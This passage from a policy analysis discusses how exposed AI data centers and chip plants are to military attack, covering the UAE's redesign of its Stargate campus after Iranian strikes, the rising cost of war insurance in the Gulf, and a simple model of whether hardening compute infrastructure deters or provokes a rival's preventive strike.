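Most of the largest American data center campuses are far from any likely enemy. China could reach some of them with submarines or long-range missiles, and the Pentagon said in 2024 that China might be developing intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. China would still find it very hard to hit dozens of sites across the country and then hit them again after repairs. Covert attacks are the more realistic danger for the United States, and distance gives little protection against them.

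China is more exposed because American ships, submarines and bombers can fire cruise missiles at it from outside its territory. In June 2025, American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back. But China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's were, and many of its large data centers are well inland. A government program begun in 2022 encourages companies to build them in western provinces, mainly because electricity is cheaper there. The United States could probably destroy a few chosen sites with conventional weapons, but shutting down China's whole AI industry that way would require a major war.

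Taiwan's chip plants are close to China, too large and delicate to bury, and take years to duplicate. The model of destroyed compute suggests that attacks on chip production cause longer delays than attacks on data centers. If so, protecting American campuses, even very well, would leave the more important target exposed. In a long war, new chip plants in Arizona would help American AI more than bunkers would.

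### Changes in the Gulf

The UAE has begun to redesign its largest AI project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the project would now probably become a network of data centers around the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials are considering adding air defenses, using blast-resistant concrete, building underground and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains.

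The $30 billion first phase should continue where it is, with some protection from aerial attack. The Emirati company G42, which leads the project, said work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or when the UAE would approve them. The UAE is changing the project's layout but has not reduced its planned size, so Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) overstates what Reuters found when it presents the redesign as a victory for Iran.

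War insurance has become scarce and expensive. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in April that the price of $100 million of coverage in the Middle East had risen from $250,000 a year to $5 million (Hoffman 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). An analyst at S&P Global said insuring Gulf real estate usually costs 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, up from well under 1 percent in peacetime (Hindustan Times, *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*). The reinsurance broker Howden Re found a smaller increase, with prices rising four- to sixfold or more (Insurance Business, *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes*).

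The limit on coverage matters more than the price. Before the war, a developer could insure one data center for up to $3 billion, but an Aon executive thought the maximum had fallen to about $100 million. Stargate UAE costs 300 times that. Full coverage at Aon's rate would have cost $1.5 billion a year, if anyone had offered it. Most of the risk therefore falls on the owners and their governments.

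The head of Pure Data Center Group said his company had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* expected cloud companies to shift projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that no cloud company can assure its Gulf customers that the disruptions will not happen again.

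Others think talk of a retreat is exaggerated. The consultancy Control Risks told Tom's Hardware that it saw "no slowdown in activity". According to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), the research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centers in the Gulf and said the war had affected only a handful of them by mid-March. DC Byte also said operators had moved major workloads elsewhere. The Canadian investor Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar. In May the UAE announced its first shipments of Nvidia chips for the campus, according to Combs's article *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* in an Emirati newspaper.

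Soliman argues that the Gulf still has patient state investors, cheap energy and a good location. The first two are strong reasons to build there, but location seems less important for AI. He calculates that a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. Few users would notice that difference in an answer that takes several seconds to generate.

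Most of these optimistic assessments date from before the attacks in July and the reported redesign in September. They were probably right that the Gulf would keep building, but overstated how likely it was to build the same way. G42 had already spread its risk before the war. Semafor reports that it had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. In October, Ukraine's digital ministry was still planning a tender for a large AI data center at home, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine seeks investment partners for AI data center*.

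### Whether a protected rival is less dangerous

If an attack would achieve little, a rival has less reason to launch one. The owner also has less reason to panic, because it can take time to find out whether a failed training run was sabotage or an accident. Frelinger and Mueller follow this reasoning in proposing to make AI infrastructure harder to disrupt.

A rival may treat protection as evidence of the owner's intentions. If a government moves its best chips into a mountain only because it is worried about drones, a rival could still conclude that it is preparing to build superintelligence and wants to make sure nobody can stop it. Missile defense has caused similar fears. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called Golden Dome, the American plan for a national missile shield, deeply destabilizing. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protection that looks like a drastic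 escalation.

In the inequality for a preventive strike, *p* × *s* × *V* > *C*, protection lowers *s*, the share of the loss that a strike would avert, but may raise *p*, the rival's estimate of the chance of domination. If *V* and *C* stay the same, protection calms the rival only when it reduces *s* by a larger factor than it increases *p*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* and *s* are both 0.5, *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. The left side is 25, which is more than *C*, so a strike looks worthwhile. Strong protection that lowers *s* to 0.3 but raises *p* to 0.6 reduces the left side to 18, and the rival no longer wants to attack. Weak protection that alarms the rival just as much but lowers *s* only to 0.45 increases the left side to 27, so conspicuous but weak protection can be worse than adding none.

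Even strong protection is dangerous while it is being built. The rival has already raised *p* to 0.6, but *s* is still 0.5, so the figure is 30 until the protection starts to work. That could take more than three years for a bunker, but very little time for copies of a model or spare transformers.

| | Why it could calm a rivalry | Why it could hurry an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and spare equipment | They work quickly and mostly protect ordinary services | A large reserve of AI chips could support a secret project |
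| Air defense | It cannot attack another country's data centers, and an attacker would need a larger, more obvious strike | It could protect a final push for superintelligence |
| Visible dispersal | No single strike gains much, and satellites can still see the sites | The rival may strike before the owner divides a large campus |
| Burial | The chips may survive a surprise attack | It is slow to build and hides what the owner is doing |
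| Distance from cities and borders | Fewer civilians would die, and a short-range attack becomes harder | An attacker may expect milder retaliation if few people die |

The last row raises a problem with MAIM's advice to build away from cities, because making a strike less deadly could also make leaders more willing to order it.

Governments could reduce the alarm by explaining what they are protecting and letting inspectors see it. A buried data center open to inspection might be less worrying than an exposed one whose purpose nobody could check. The two sides could also protect their sites at the same pace, so that neither expects the other to be safe from attack first. Both would need to start before either believed superintelligence was close.

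Protecting data centers in the Gulf is less likely to look like a bid for dominance, since Iran is not competing to build superintelligence. But Iran has a reason to act before the UAE finishes its defenses, because threats against the data centers will carry less weight as computing is spread across more locations. Its November threats against American data centers still under construction fit that incentive, though they may just have been another attempt to frighten investors.
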